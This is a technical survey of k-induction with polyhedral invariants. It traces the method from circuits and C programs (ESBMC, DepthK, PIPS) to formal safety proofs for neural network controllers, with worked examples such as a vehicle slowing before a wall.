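# k-Induction with Polyhedral Invariants for Neural Network Controllers in Closed-Loop Control

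## Controllers in a loop, safety and proof by induction

k-induction is a technique for proving that a system never enters a bad state. It checks the first k steps from every starting point and then shows that any k good steps in a row lead to another good one, so the proof covers runs of any length. *Model Checking Embedded C Software using k-Induction and Invariants (extended version)* (2015) joined the technique to invariants, facts that hold on every pass of a program's loop, in order to verify C programs that run inside larger devices. Invariants that take the form of linear inequalities describe a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, hence the name polyhedral invariants. The open question is whether the same combination can certify a neural network that steers a physical or computer system, where each decision changes what the network receives next.

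### The closed loop as a transition system

At each tick of its clock, a digital controller reads the state s of the plant (the system under control), the network N computes a control input u = N(s), and the plant moves to a next state s' = f(s, u). The next tick starts from s', so the plant and network form a closed loop. Substituting N(s) for u gives s' = f(s, N(s)), a single map from states to states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts from this same map.

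How long a tick lasts depends on the plant. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) describes a dosing system in which the network reads a patient's age, weight, temperature, white blood cell count and blood concentration of the antibiotic vancomycin, and picks a dose every twelve hours. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines an aircraft collision-avoidance system that adjusts the heading once a second. The plant need not be physical. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) studies Aurora, a network that raises, holds or lowers the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet. Aurora's state is a window of recent statistics on packet loss and delay, and each tick drops the oldest entry and adds a new one.

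Nobody has a formula for how the Internet will respond to a faster sender, so a model of Aurora has to allow several next states after the same decision. A transition system allows this. It consists of a set of states, a subset I of initial states, and a step relation T that contains every pair (s, s') such that the system can move from s to s'. A run starts in I and follows T, and a state is reachable if some run arrives at it. The state does not need to include the control input, because N(s) can replace it wherever it occurs. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) gives a small example in which the state is an integer that starts at 0, a negative network output adds 1 to it, and any other output resets it to 0. If the network's output is negative at 0, 1 and 2 and positive at 3, the system repeats 0, 1, 2, 3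 forever.

A safety property is a condition that every reachable state must satisfy, with no time limit. For the counter, it might be 0 ≤ s ≤ 3. In the dosing system, the concentration must never pass the toxic threshold. The aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally of another when vertical separation is lost. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines safety over all initial states and all times t ≥ 0. *Closing the Loop* (2026) instead builds a fixed number of steps T into its definition of a neural feedback system. A proof for T steps may be enough for a manoeuvre that ends, but a congestion controller keeps running, and the proof does not cover what happens after step T.

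### ReLU networks and network verifiers

A feed-forward network passes numbers through its layers in one direction. Each layer applies an affine map, which multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function to each entry. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed afterwards.

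Take a controller with one input and two hidden neurons,

h₁ = max(0, s − 1), h₂ = max(0, −s − 1), u = h₂ − h₁.

At s = 3 the affine map gives 2 and −4. The ReLU step keeps the 2 and turns the −4 into 0, so u = −2. At s = 0.5 both numbers are negative, so both neurons output 0 and u = 0. With the plant s' = s + u, the state 3 moves to 1 and the state 0.5 stays where it is. The network follows one straight line below −1, another between −1 and 1, and a third above 1. This is typical of ReLU networks, which reduce to a single affine map once we fix which neurons are on and which are off. The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns. Each of the 45 networks in the collision-avoidance system has six layers of 50 neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Everett (2021) notes in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that exact analysis of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known exact method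 avoids exponential work in the worst case.

A network verifier takes such a network, a pre-condition on its input and a post-condition on its output. The post-condition normally describes behaviour the user does not want. The verifier either finds an input that meets both conditions (SAT, for satisfiable) or proves that none exists (UNSAT). In a toy example from Amir and colleagues, the network's output should always exceed 5, so the query leaves the input free and asks for an output of at most 5. A correct verifier returns SAT and can give the input (0, −1), which produces an output of 0. Running the network once on that input confirms the result. UNSAT is more valuable for safety because it covers infinitely many inputs, but it is harder to check independently.

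Solvers reach UNSAT by computing bounds. In the two-neuron controller, if s lies between −3 and 3, then each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 2, so u lies between −2 and 2. This rules out any stronger control input without testing individual values of s. For the next state s + u, the same reasoning gives a range of −5 to 5, which is too wide because it pairs the largest state with the largest control input, a combination the network never produces. Everett warns of this overestimate in closed-loop analysis. Splitting the input range at −1 and 1 makes the network a straight line on each piece, and the bounds then give the true range, −1 to 1. The tool α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues describe, applies this principle at scale. It computes linear bounds over a region, splits the region where the bounds are inconclusive, and processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

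A solver can also return a third result, "unknown", when it runs out of time or precision. This result gives no information about the network. The annual competition for these tools gives 10 points for a correct answer of either kind, none for "unknown" and a penalty of 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 round had 3,618 problems, on networks with a few hundred to 138 million parameters. A claim about several ticks of a control loop involves several applications of the same network, and the competition's specification language could not express such properties until version 2.0 in 2026.

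Sources differ on how much of the control loop a verifier can handle. Sirman and colleagues say that these tools consider the network without the plant, and Zhou and Tripakis made a similar criticism in 2023. Li and colleagues, however, put the plant, network and condition into one computation graph and bound the whole expression. The criticism applies more to the traditional query format than to the newest tools, although a tool still cannot handle a plant whose rule uses operations it does not support.

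### Why testing does not settle safety

Testing can be very misleading, as the collision-avoidance networks show. Bak and Tran studied these networks, which compress a large lookup table, under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every command, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. When the two aircraft started at different altitudes and were closing vertically, a batch contained 0.07 near-collisions on average, or about seven in 150 million runs. An evaluator who ran one batch would most likely have seen none.

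Bak and Tran then worked backwards from the collision states and usually found a failure in under a minute. In one, the system turned the aircraft back into the path of an intruder it was already moving away from. In another, the aircraft was flying at 964 feet per second. The random simulations had missed this region of failures, and the fastest aircraft in the seven or so failures they found flew at 343 feet per second.

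Verifying the network alone does not prove that the closed loop is safe. A verifier can prove a property of one execution of the network, such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, command a turn". That property does not cover where the aircraft goes after the turn or what the network commands a second later. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still violate safety through errors that build up over a long run.

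Simulation therefore cannot prove that a controller is safe, because it tests only a few of infinitely many starting states and follows each for a finite number of steps. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes the search for failing runs as falsification, which is good at exposing bugs but gives a weaker guarantee than verification. Bounded model checking uses a solver to cover all starting states together, but only for a fixed number of steps. An earlier tool by Amir and colleagues, which used this method, could find violations but could not prove their absence without strong assumptions, such as every run ending after very few steps. A guarantee for all time needs an argument that does not involve following runs.

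### Inductive invariants and polyhedra

Induction supplies that argument. An inductive invariant is a set J of states that meets three conditions:

1. J contains every initial state.
2. No step leaves J: if s is in J and the system can move from s to s', then s' is in J.
3. J contains no bad state.

The first two conditions keep every run inside J, and the last ensures that every state in J is safe. None of them depends on the time step. For the counter, J can be the set 0 ≤ s ≤ 3, since it contains the initial state 0, the states 0, 1 and 2 move to 1, 2 and 3, and 3 moves back to 0.

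Sirman and colleagues use the same reasoning for vancomycin. Let J be the set of states in which the concentration c is at most the toxic threshold C. The system stays in J if the dose N(c) that the network chooses never raises the concentration by more than C − c. In their model the peak rise from a dose is proportional to its size, so with the patient's other readings held fixed, the condition becomes c + κ·N(c) ≤ C, where κ is a constant for each patient. This inequality is linear in the network's input and output, and a network verifier can check it. A separate machine-checked proof shows that if the inequality holds, the modelled patient stays safe after any number of doses.

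In both examples the safety property serves as its own invariant, but often it does not. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* shows why with a two-variable program. The program starts with x = 1 and y = 1 and repeatedly replaces x with x + 1 and y with y + x, using the old value of x each time. Its first states are (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 7), and the property y ≥ 1 always holds. Yet the property fails the second condition, because the state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies y ≥ 1 and one step takes it to x = 0, y = 0. The program never reaches x = −1, but the induction step must cover every state that satisfies the property. A state like x = −1, y = 1 is called a counterexample to induction. It means that the proof attempt fails, but the system may still be safe.

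Strengthening the claim fixes this. If x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 both hold, then x + 1 ≥ 0 and y + x ≥ 1 hold after the step, so the pair is inductive although y ≥ 1 alone is not. In this program, we can prove x ≥ 0 first and then use it to prove y ≥ 1. Bradley's variant replaces x with x + y instead of x + 1. There, x ≥ 0 is not inductive by itself, since from x = 0, y = −1 the next x is −1. As before, y ≥ 1 is not inductive by itself either, so only the pair is inductive.

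Bagnara, Hill and Zaffanella, in *Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification*, define a convex polyhedron as the solution set of a finite number of linear inequalities, such as x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, or equivalently as an intersection of finitely many half-spaces. In matrix form it is the set of states s with As ≤ b, with one row of A for each face. A box is a polyhedron, but a disc or the union of two separate boxes is not. Bagnara and colleagues trace the use of polyhedra in program analysis to Cousot and Halbwachs, who computed linear invariants automatically from a program's text. Polyhedra also suit ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, but a given closed loop is not guaranteed to have a polyhedral invariant.

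### Three views of the method

One view is that k-induction with polyhedral invariants can prove that a neural network controller keeps its plant safe for all time, because the control loop provides the loop that induction needs. Amir and colleagues apply k-induction to the whole transition system, network and environment together. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) does the same, with k + 1 copies of the network in the query for the induction step. A controller that wakes, reads, acts and waits is much like the software that engineers already verify with k-induction. *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (2020), for example, describes a k-induction tool for embedded C programs with a single unbounded main loop.

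One objection to this is that the network itself has no repeated steps for induction to use. Li and colleagues describe a feed-forward network as a directed acyclic graph, which data pass through once. A verifier already decides questions about that single pass without induction. The repetition comes entirely from the plant model, and each further step adds another copy of the network to a problem that is hard with one. Amir and colleagues themselves compare reasoning about several invocations to reasoning about a much larger network.

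Others accept that safety for all time needs a proof but doubt that k-induction is the best way to get one. Sirman and colleagues needed only a one-step invariant. Zhou and Tripakis also use one-step invariants, but they report that checking even one step as a single formula is infeasible in practice, so they split the check between a network verifier and a general solver. Control theorists often look for a barrier certificate, a function of the state whose level sets separate reachable states from unsafe ones. When a one-step invariant can be found, checking longer runs of good states takes more computation without adding safety, so the case for k-induction depends on controllers for which such an invariant is hard to find.

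## k-induction with polyhedral invariants as built for C programs

### From circuits to programs

k-induction began as a way to check digital circuits. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, set it out for finite state machines, where a state is a list of bits and a SAT solver searches for values that make a logical formula true. According to Sheeran, in *SAT-based verification*, Stålmarck invented the basic method during a talk by Koen Claessen on inductive proofs of circuits. Engineers in Sweden had used SAT-based checking since 1989, mostly on safety-critical systems such as railway control programs.

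A solver can look for a path of length 0, 1, 2 and so on from an initial state to a bad one. If a bad state is reachable, this search eventually finds it. Otherwise the search never ends, because every state has a successor. Sheeran and colleagues stop the search when it has covered every path that starts in an initial state and visits no state twice, or when no run of k good states can lead to a bad one.

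Their example is a three-bit ring counter, in which a single 1 cycles through the states (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Each step turns (a, b, c) into (c, a, b). Suppose we want to prove that a and b are never both 1. Ordinary induction fails because the unreachable state (1,0,1) satisfies the property but moves to (1,1,0), which violates it. Assuming the property holds for two states in a row is not enough either, since (0,1,1) moves to (1,0,1) and then to (1,1,0). But the only state that leads to (0,1,1) is (1,1,0), which violates the property. No three states in a row that satisfy the property can therefore precede a violation, and the proof succeeds at k = 3. The stronger property that exactly one bit is 1 needs only k = 1, so a larger k can make up for a weaker property.

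Increasing k does not always make the inductive step succeed. If some unreachable good states form a cycle with an exit to a bad state, a path can go round the cycle until it has passed through k good states and then reach the bad one. Sheeran and colleagues therefore exclude paths that repeat a state. This makes the method complete for finite-state systems, so it always ends with a proof or an error trace. However, the number of constraints grows with the square of the path length, and the longest path without repeats may be far too long to check.

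They tried the method on circuits from the chip maker Xilinx, proving that an optimised design always gave the same output as its specification. A 64-bit counter took about one second at k = 1. Adding one, two or three pipeline stages (extra delays) to an 11-bit counter raised the required k to 3, 7 and 11, and the time to 46, 283 and 526 seconds. Proofs could also be slow at a small k, and an 11-bit counter that could load a new value at any tick took 2,938 seconds at k = 1.

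k-induction is harder to apply to programs than to circuits because a circuit has one rule that updates its whole state at every tick, while a program may have several loops, some nested. Scratch, an earlier k-induction tool for C, checked for data races on IBM's Cell processor and required users to write loop invariants by hand. Rocha, Ismail and colleagues (2015) set out to remove that manual work in *Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants*. They built their algorithm into ESBMC, a model checker that translates a C program and a property into a formula for an SMT solver, which is a SAT solver extended with theories such as arithmetic. They call the version that adds polyhedral invariants DepthK.

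### The three checks on a summation loop

Rocha and colleagues explain the algorithm with a program that adds a constant a to a running total n times:

```
i = 1; sn = 0;       /* n: any 32-bit value from 1 up */
while (i <= n) { sn = sn + a; i = i + 1; }
assert(sn == n * a);
```

Bounded model checking would have to unroll this loop up to 2³² − 1 times to cover every n. The k-induction algorithm instead replaces the loop with k copies of its body, each inside an if-statement so that a run can finish early. It does this for three checks, which differ in their starting values and in what follows the last copy.

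The **base case** checks for a real bug, starting from the program's own initial values. An unwinding assumption after the last copy of the loop body discards every run that is still in the loop. The check is I ∧ T ∧ σ ⇒ φ, where I is the initial condition, T is the unrolled program, σ is the exit condition (here i > n) and φ is the property. Only runs with n = 1 satisfy the assumption when k = 1, and only those with n = 1 or n = 2 when k = 2.

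The **forward condition** checks whether the unrolling covers every run of the loop. It keeps the same start but replaces the assumption with an unwinding assertion, giving I ∧ T ⇒ σ ∧ φ, so the solver must now prove that every run has left the loop. This fails at k = 2 because a run with n = 3 has one pass left. If the program limited n to 10, the check would succeed at k = 10 and complete the proof without induction. Since n has no such limit, the check fails at every k the algorithm tries.

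The **inductive step** covers runs that are too long to unroll. It assigns arbitrary values to the variables that the loop changes or uses in its stopping condition, then runs k copies of the body. After the last copy, it assumes that the loop has ended and checks the property. The formula is γ ∧ σ ⇒ φ, where γ is the unrolled program with the arbitrary starting values. The step also stores the state at each pass and discards runs in which a state equals the one before it. The completeness argument for circuits requires comparing every pair of states, which could overwhelm the solver. Comparing only consecutive states does not exclude longer cycles, so the guarantee that the method eventually finishes no longer applies.

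Arbitrary starting values make the inductive step fail on the summation loop. Let a = 2 and n = 3, and start at i = 3 with sn = 0. The loop is still running, so the assertion is not yet violated. One pass gives sn = 2 and i = 4, the loop ends, and the assertion fails because it requires sn = 6. Starting at i = 2 with sn = 0 leads to the same kind of failure after two passes, and a similar start exists for any k smaller than n. The proof needs the invariant sn = (i − 1)·a, which holds at the start and is preserved because each pass adds a to sn and 1 to i. Together with i ≤ n + 1, it gives i = n + 1 and sn = n·a when the loop ends.

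Rocha and colleagues report that the solver proves this step easily, but their printed code does not show how. Its invariants bound i and n but not sn. The code also assigns the arbitrary values to a stored copy of the state, so i and sn still start at 1 and 0, and k copies of the loop body cover only values of n up to k. Rocha and colleagues describe the general method as assigning arbitrary values to all loop variables, so the listing may contain a mistake. Either way, the example does not show that bounds on i and n are enough.

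The algorithm first checks the base case at k = 1 and returns "false" if it finds a violation. Otherwise it raises k to 2 before it tries the forward condition and then the inductive step, because loops usually need at least two unrollings. If both fail, it checks the base case at k = 2, raises k to 3, and continues this way up to a limit of 100, after which it returns "unknown". When the forward condition or inductive step runs at k, the base case has therefore been checked only up to k − 1. As a safeguard in *Model Checking Embedded C Software using k-Induction and Invariants (extended version)*, the algorithm raises k by 5 after either check succeeds and runs the base case again before it returns "true". The stated reason is that invariants over-approximate the program, but the extra run also covers the base case at k.

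### How PIPS derives the invariants

The polyhedral invariants come from PIPS, a compiler framework for C and Fortran developed over nearly two decades. PIPS first gives each statement an affine transformer, a set of linear relations between the variables' values before and after the statement. It builds these transformers for single statements, then blocks, then whole functions. It then carries known facts forward through the program, using the transformers to work out what holds at each point.

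In the summation loop, the transformer for the first statement of the body is sn′ = sn + a, with i and n unchanged, where the prime marks the new value. The transformer for the second is i′ = i + 1. Combining the two gives the transformer for one full pass. Before the loop, i = 1 and n ≥ 1. Each pass increases i, and the loop runs only while i ≤ n. From these facts, PIPS derives 1 ≤ i ≤ n inside the loop and i ≥ n + 1 after it, which are the invariants in the example. If a is a known number such as 2, the missing relation sn = (i − 1)·a is also linear. If the analysis treats a as a symbol, the relation contains the product a·i, which linear inequalities cannot express.

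PIPS writes its invariants as comments in the source code. DepthK translates them into valid C, for instance by changing `2j < 5t` to `2*j < 5*t`. The invariants can refer to a variable's value at the start of a function, so DepthK adds variables to store those values. It then inserts each invariant into the program as an `assume` statement, which tells the solver to ignore any state where the condition is false. In the inductive step, this removes unreachable starting points such as i = −7. The solver does not prove the assumptions, so a mistake in PIPS or in the translation could remove a reachable state and hide a real bug.

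### Results on loop benchmarks

Rocha and colleagues tested the algorithm on the 142 programs in the Loops category of the 2015 Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), with a limit of 15 minutes per program. They compared DepthK with ESBMC using k-induction alone and ESBMC using bounded model checking:

| | DepthK | k-induction alone | Bounded model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition score | 141 | 115 | 66 |
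| Programs solved | 66% | 53% | not given |
| Timeouts | 6% | 10% | not given |
| No answer for other reasons | 28% | 37% | not given |
| Total time | 11,518 s | 15,320 s | about 3,100 s |

DepthK proved 6% of the programs through the forward condition, while k-induction alone proved none that way. Invariants can therefore help show that a loop has finished, in addition to strengthening the inductive step.

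Rocha and colleagues attribute the 28% that DepthK left unsolved to invariants that were too weak, either because of the transformers or because the required invariant was not convex. An affine transformer, for example, cannot express that x equals y times z. And if a program keeps x either below −1 or above 1, any polyhedron that contains both groups of states also contains states where x = 0, so it cannot prove that x is never zero.

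A second run, in the extended paper, used newer versions of the tools on a different machine. DepthK scored 140, ESBMC 105, the k-induction mode of a rival tool called CPAchecker 101, and the bounded model checker CBMC with k-induction added 53. The scoring rules give two points for a proof and one for a bug, and subtract 6 for a false alarm and 12 for a wrong proof. DepthK had 94 correct answers and one false alarm, which works out at 52 proofs and 42 bugs. ESBMC's 70 correct answers work out at 35 of each. Most of the gain was therefore in proofs. (The 52 proofs exceed the 49 correct programs that the original paper lists among the 142, so it has probably swapped that number with the 93 faulty ones.)

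DepthK no longer saved time in the second run, where it took 190 minutes and ESBMC took 142. The extended paper attributes the difference to the time spent generating invariants.

### Embedded and control software

The advantage disappeared on embedded programs. The extended paper adds 34 of them, including code for car control, fax machines and signal processing, all free of known bugs. DepthK proved 17, ESBMC without invariants 18 and CBMC 15. CPAchecker proved 27 in under two minutes, whether or not it generated invariants, while DepthK took 78 minutes in total. The paper attributes DepthK's results to weak and non-convex invariants and to errors in the tool itself. Because the test set is small and the tool was unfinished, these results are weak evidence against polyhedral invariants, but they don't support the idea that such invariants help with embedded code.

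*Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* reports a harder test on 179 requirements for two prototype Ford controllers. One decides when to open and close the driveline, and the other calculates clutch and engine torque. Their code was about 1,400 and 2,500 lines long and relied heavily on floating-point numbers. The best of the eleven open-source tools gave an answer for about 20% of the requirements, and ESBMC for 10%. DepthK failed on most of the requirements because of an ESBMC bug that sent faulty input to the solver.

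In the same benchmark, a simple k-induction add-on for CBMC, designed for single-loop programs, reached 63%. It used no generated invariants and left out the forward condition, which a main loop that runs forever can never satisfy. A commercial tool built for this kind of code reached 80%, and the two tools gave conflicting results on three requirements for the driveline controller. These results suggest that fitting k-induction to the structure of the control loop can matter more than adding invariants. But the code came from open-loop models, which contain the controller without the plant, so the properties did not depend on how a vehicle would respond.

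### ESBMC in 2026

The most detailed account of ESBMC's later development comes from its own developers, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026), who survey the tool's history in *ESBMC*. Cordeiro is the tool's lead developer and a co-founder of VeriBee, a company that grew out of the research. They disclose these ties and report that 26 of their 107 sources come from the team or its institutional pages.

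ESBMC now strengthens a failed inductive step in two ways. The first is interval analysis, which computes a range for each variable and adds it as an assumption. In 2024 this increased the number of programs proved correct by up to 7%. These ranges form a box, which is quick to compute but cannot express a relation between variables such as sn = (i − 1)·a.

The other source of invariants is a language model. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, including Cordeiro, 2026) first tries ESBMC alone. If that fails, it tests simple comparisons between two variables or between a variable and a constant before asking a language model for a candidate. ESBMC accepts a candidate only if it is inductive, and then checks whether the accepted facts together imply the property. A bad suggestion therefore wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, whereas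 DepthK assumed the invariants it received were correct.

One example starts with x = 1 and an arbitrary y. While x ≤ 10, the loop sets y to 10 − x and then adds 1 to x, and the program must end with y < 10. Simple comparisons give x ≥ 1, which is not enough to prove this. The model proposes two candidate invariants, "y = 0" and "x = 1 or x + y = 11". ESBMC rejects the first but keeps the second, which completes the proof because x is at least 11 after the loop, so y is at most 0. PIPS could not have expressed the second invariant as a polyhedron, because it describes two lines. If y can start as any integer, no polyhedral invariant at the head of the loop can prove the property. A polyhedron that contains every starting state and the final state x = 11, y = 0 must also contain x = 11, y = 10, which violates the property.

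Pirzada and colleagues tested five models, and the best solved 431 of 499 problems in the best of three similar runs. The search through simple comparisons solved 75 without a language model. The weakest model benefited most from the symbolic steps, which raised its total from 307 to 342. The best model solved 127 of 133 problems in an established invariant benchmark, but only 85 of 154 in a more realistic set that kept programs with arrays, pointers and nested loops.

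SV-COMP provides a more independent measure. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes a competition with 61 verifiers for C and 36,402 C tasks. ESBMC's k-induction version came second in the category for checking whether a program can reach an error, with 11,037 points to CPAchecker's 12,866 (SV-COMP, 2026). It did less well on loops, scoring 731 of a possible 1,319 points, against 793 for CPAchecker and 982 for the top scorer. It did not finish in the overall top three.

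*ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) applies the tool to programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that read their inputs, compute and set their outputs in each scan. With a small k, k-induction can prove properties of these programs that do not depend on stored state, but it may return "unknown" when the loop carries state from one scan to the next. A controller that steers a plant is one of the harder cases because the plant's state carries over at every tick.

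## The three checks written out for a neural network controller

The formulas for C programs need a change before they fit a control loop. Rocha and colleagues check the property after the loop ends, so their base case and inductive step are implications that assume the exit condition σ. A controller runs in a `while (true)` loop, which never exits, so σ is always false. An implication with a false premise is always true, so both checks would pass for any controller and any property, even one that fails at the first tick. The property therefore has to move inside the loop, where it applies to the state at every tick.

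### The checks as formulas

Let I(s) mean that s is an initial state and P(s) that s satisfies the safety property. A sequence of states is a path if the closed loop produces each state from the one before it:

Path(s₀, …, sₖ): s₁ = f(s₀, N(s₀)), s₂ = f(s₁, N(s₁)), …, sₖ = f(sₖ₋₁, N(sₖ₋₁))

Each equation contains its own copy of N, with the same weights but a different input. A check passes when a solver proves that the formula in the table has no solution.

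| Check | Formula | Copies of N | What a solution is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | I(s₀) ∧ Path(s₀, …, sₖ₋₁) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ₋₁)) | k − 1 | a real violation |
| Forward condition | I(s₀) ∧ Path(s₀, …, sₖ) | k | a run that is still going after k steps |
| Inductive step | P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ Path(s₀, …, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ) | k | a counterexample to induction |

Beyer, Dangl and Wendler (2015), in *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants*, give formulas of this form for programs, with a general step relation in place of the closed loop. At k = 1 the base case contains no network, because it only checks the initial states against the property. The copy counts assume that the property concerns the plant's state. A property about the control input, such as "never lower the sending rate when the network is clear", needs one more copy of the neural network to compute the decision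 in the last state.

An engineer can replay a solution to the base case in a simulator and watch the controller fail. A solution to the inductive step, however, may start from an unreachable state s₀. *CIll* (2026), a paper on generating invariants with language models, points out that s₀ must be unreachable if the property is true. If s₀ were reachable, a real run could continue from it into the violation.

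If the plant is uncertain, its rule takes an extra argument w, such as a gust of wind or the next packet-loss reading, and becomes s' = f(s, N(s), w). Each step has its own w, which the solver can set to any value within stated limits. A proof that no solution exists then covers every sequence of disturbances within those limits.

The inductive step is valid only if s₀ is free. Beyer and colleagues found that ESBMC, at that time, gave arbitrary values only to the variables in a loop's stopping condition and left the others at their initial values. When they implemented this shortcut in their own tool, CPAchecker, it produced 263 wrong proofs on 2,814 programs. A control loop has no stopping condition, so the shortcut would free no variables, and the inductive step would only extend the base case by one tick.

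### A vehicle that slows down before a wall

Consider a vehicle at position p that moves a distance v in each tick, with a wall at p = 10. The controller is a network with a single ReLU neuron. It reads p and v and sets the next speed:

p' = p + v,  v' = 0.5·ReLU(10 − p − v)

Since p + v is the next position, the neuron computes the gap that will remain after the current move, and the network sets the next speed to half of that gap. The vehicle starts at rest with 0 ≤ p ≤ 5, and the property is p ≤ 10. Starting from p = 5, the first five positions are 5, 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375. The gap keeps halving, so the vehicle approaches the wall without passing it.

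At k = 1, the base case passes because every starting position is at most 5. The inductive step fails because the state p = 10, v = 1 satisfies the property, but one tick later the vehicle is at 11. The controller would never bring the vehicle to the wall at that speed, but the property doesn't limit speed, so the solver can start from this state.

At k = 2 the base case covers two states and passes again, since v = 0 keeps the vehicle in place for the first tick. In the inductive step, call the positions p₀, p₁ and p₂. The solver may assume p₀ ≤ 10 and p₁ ≤ 10. The network chose the speed v₁ from the gap 10 − p₁, which cannot be negative under that assumption, so the neuron is on and v₁ = 0.5·(10 − p₁). Therefore

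p₂ = p₁ + v₁ = p₁ + 5 − 0.5·p₁ = 5 + 0.5·p₁ ≤ 10.

No counterexample exists, and the property holds for all time. The extra good state rules out p = 10, v = 1, because the next position would already break the property. It also determines whether the neuron is on or off, so the solver has no cases to split. The formula contains two copies of the network, but the second only sets v₂, which does not affect p₂.

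### Adding an invariant that has already been proved

Let J be a polyhedral invariant As ≤ b that some earlier step has proved. It enters the inductive step as a further assumption about the starting state:

J(s₀) ∧ P(s₀) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ Path(s₀, …, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

Beyer and colleagues add the invariant only at the first state, whereas Rocha and colleagues insert assumptions wherever their invariant generator supplies them. If J is inductive, assuming it at the first state is enough, since J(s₀) implies J at every later state. Repeating J at later states can still help a solver that works with bounds, because it limits the input to each copy of the network.

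Using J adds little work for the solver, since each row of A is one linear inequality on the input. Proving that J is an invariant takes more work. If the initial states also form a polyhedron, linear programming can check that J contains them. The solver must then show that J(s) ∧ s' = f(s, N(s)) ∧ ¬J(s') has no solution. A state is outside J if it violates any of the inequalities, so this check splits into one query per face, each with a single copy of N.

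For the vehicle, J is p + v ≤ 10, which has one face. It holds at the start, where p + v is at most 5. If it holds before a tick, then p' ≤ 10, the neuron is on, and p' + v' = 5 + 0.5·p' ≤ 10, so it also holds after the tick. With J available, the inductive step succeeds at k = 1, because the next position is p + v, which J limits to at most 10. This last check does not involve the network, because the proof of J already accounts for all the relevant controller behavior.

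Both proofs use the same calculation, 5 + 10/2 ≤ 10. J is the statement that the next position will be good, and the proof at k = 2 obtained the same fact by assuming a second good state. *2LS for Program Analysis* (2023), which describes a verification tool for C, gives the general trade-off that k-induction can use a simpler invariant but requires a more complex check. Here the simpler invariant is p ≤ 10, the original property to be proved.

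*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) applies a version of the same idea to barrier certificates. It defines a K-inductive barrier certificate as a function B of the state with three thresholds γ ≤ δ < η. B must be at most γ in the first K states of every run and at least η in every unsafe state. Whenever B is at most δ in K consecutive states, it must also be at most δ in the next state. These conditions amount to a base case and an inductive step for the property B ≤ δ, and the definition has no forward condition. If the unsafe region starts at p = 11, the vehicle's position is a certificate for K = 2, with γ = 5, δ = 10 and η = 11. It is not a certificate for K = 1, since a vehicle at p = 10 may still be moving.

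The name covers more than one definition, however. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets B rise by at most a fixed amount ε in one step, but requires that from any state where B is at most 0, B is no higher k steps later than it was at that state. The vehicle's position, with or without an added constant, fails these conditions as a choice of B for every k above 1. A vehicle that starts at p = 5 reaches 7.5 after two ticks and never returns to 5.

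### How the formulas reach a solver

A tool can pose the inductive step to a network verifier by chaining the k copies of N into one larger network whose input is s₀, with the plant's update after each copy. If f is linear, the update is another affine layer, with extra connections that carry the old state past N. The tool also exposes the intermediate states as outputs, so the output condition can require s₁ through sₖ₋₁ to be good and sₖ to be bad.

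Before version 2.0 of the verifiers' specification language, users had to merge the copies of the network into one model file. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), this prevented solvers from sharing bounds between the copies. It also meant that engineers verified a different file from the one they deployed. Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks, mark one as equal to another, and connect them with arithmetic. A query for k = 2 can declare N twice and set the second copy's input to the plant's response to the first copy's output.

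Amir and colleagues send their queries to Marabou, a verifier for piecewise-linear networks. Extra copies of the network can make the running time grow exponentially, so the researchers add equations that narrow the search. For Aurora, the equations require two consecutive windows of measurements to agree on every entry they share. Without these equations, the solver could pair histories that no connection could produce in sequence.

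In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) used Marabou to check a network that steers a spacecraft to a docking point. The network has two hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons. With a fixed tick length, the approximate orbital equations make the next state linear in position, velocity and thrust, so the closed loop is piecewise linear. They checked for progress rather than safety. After k ticks, either the distance to the target or the speed had to be smaller than before. Euclidean distance contains a square root, so they used |x| + |y| instead and measured speed the same way.

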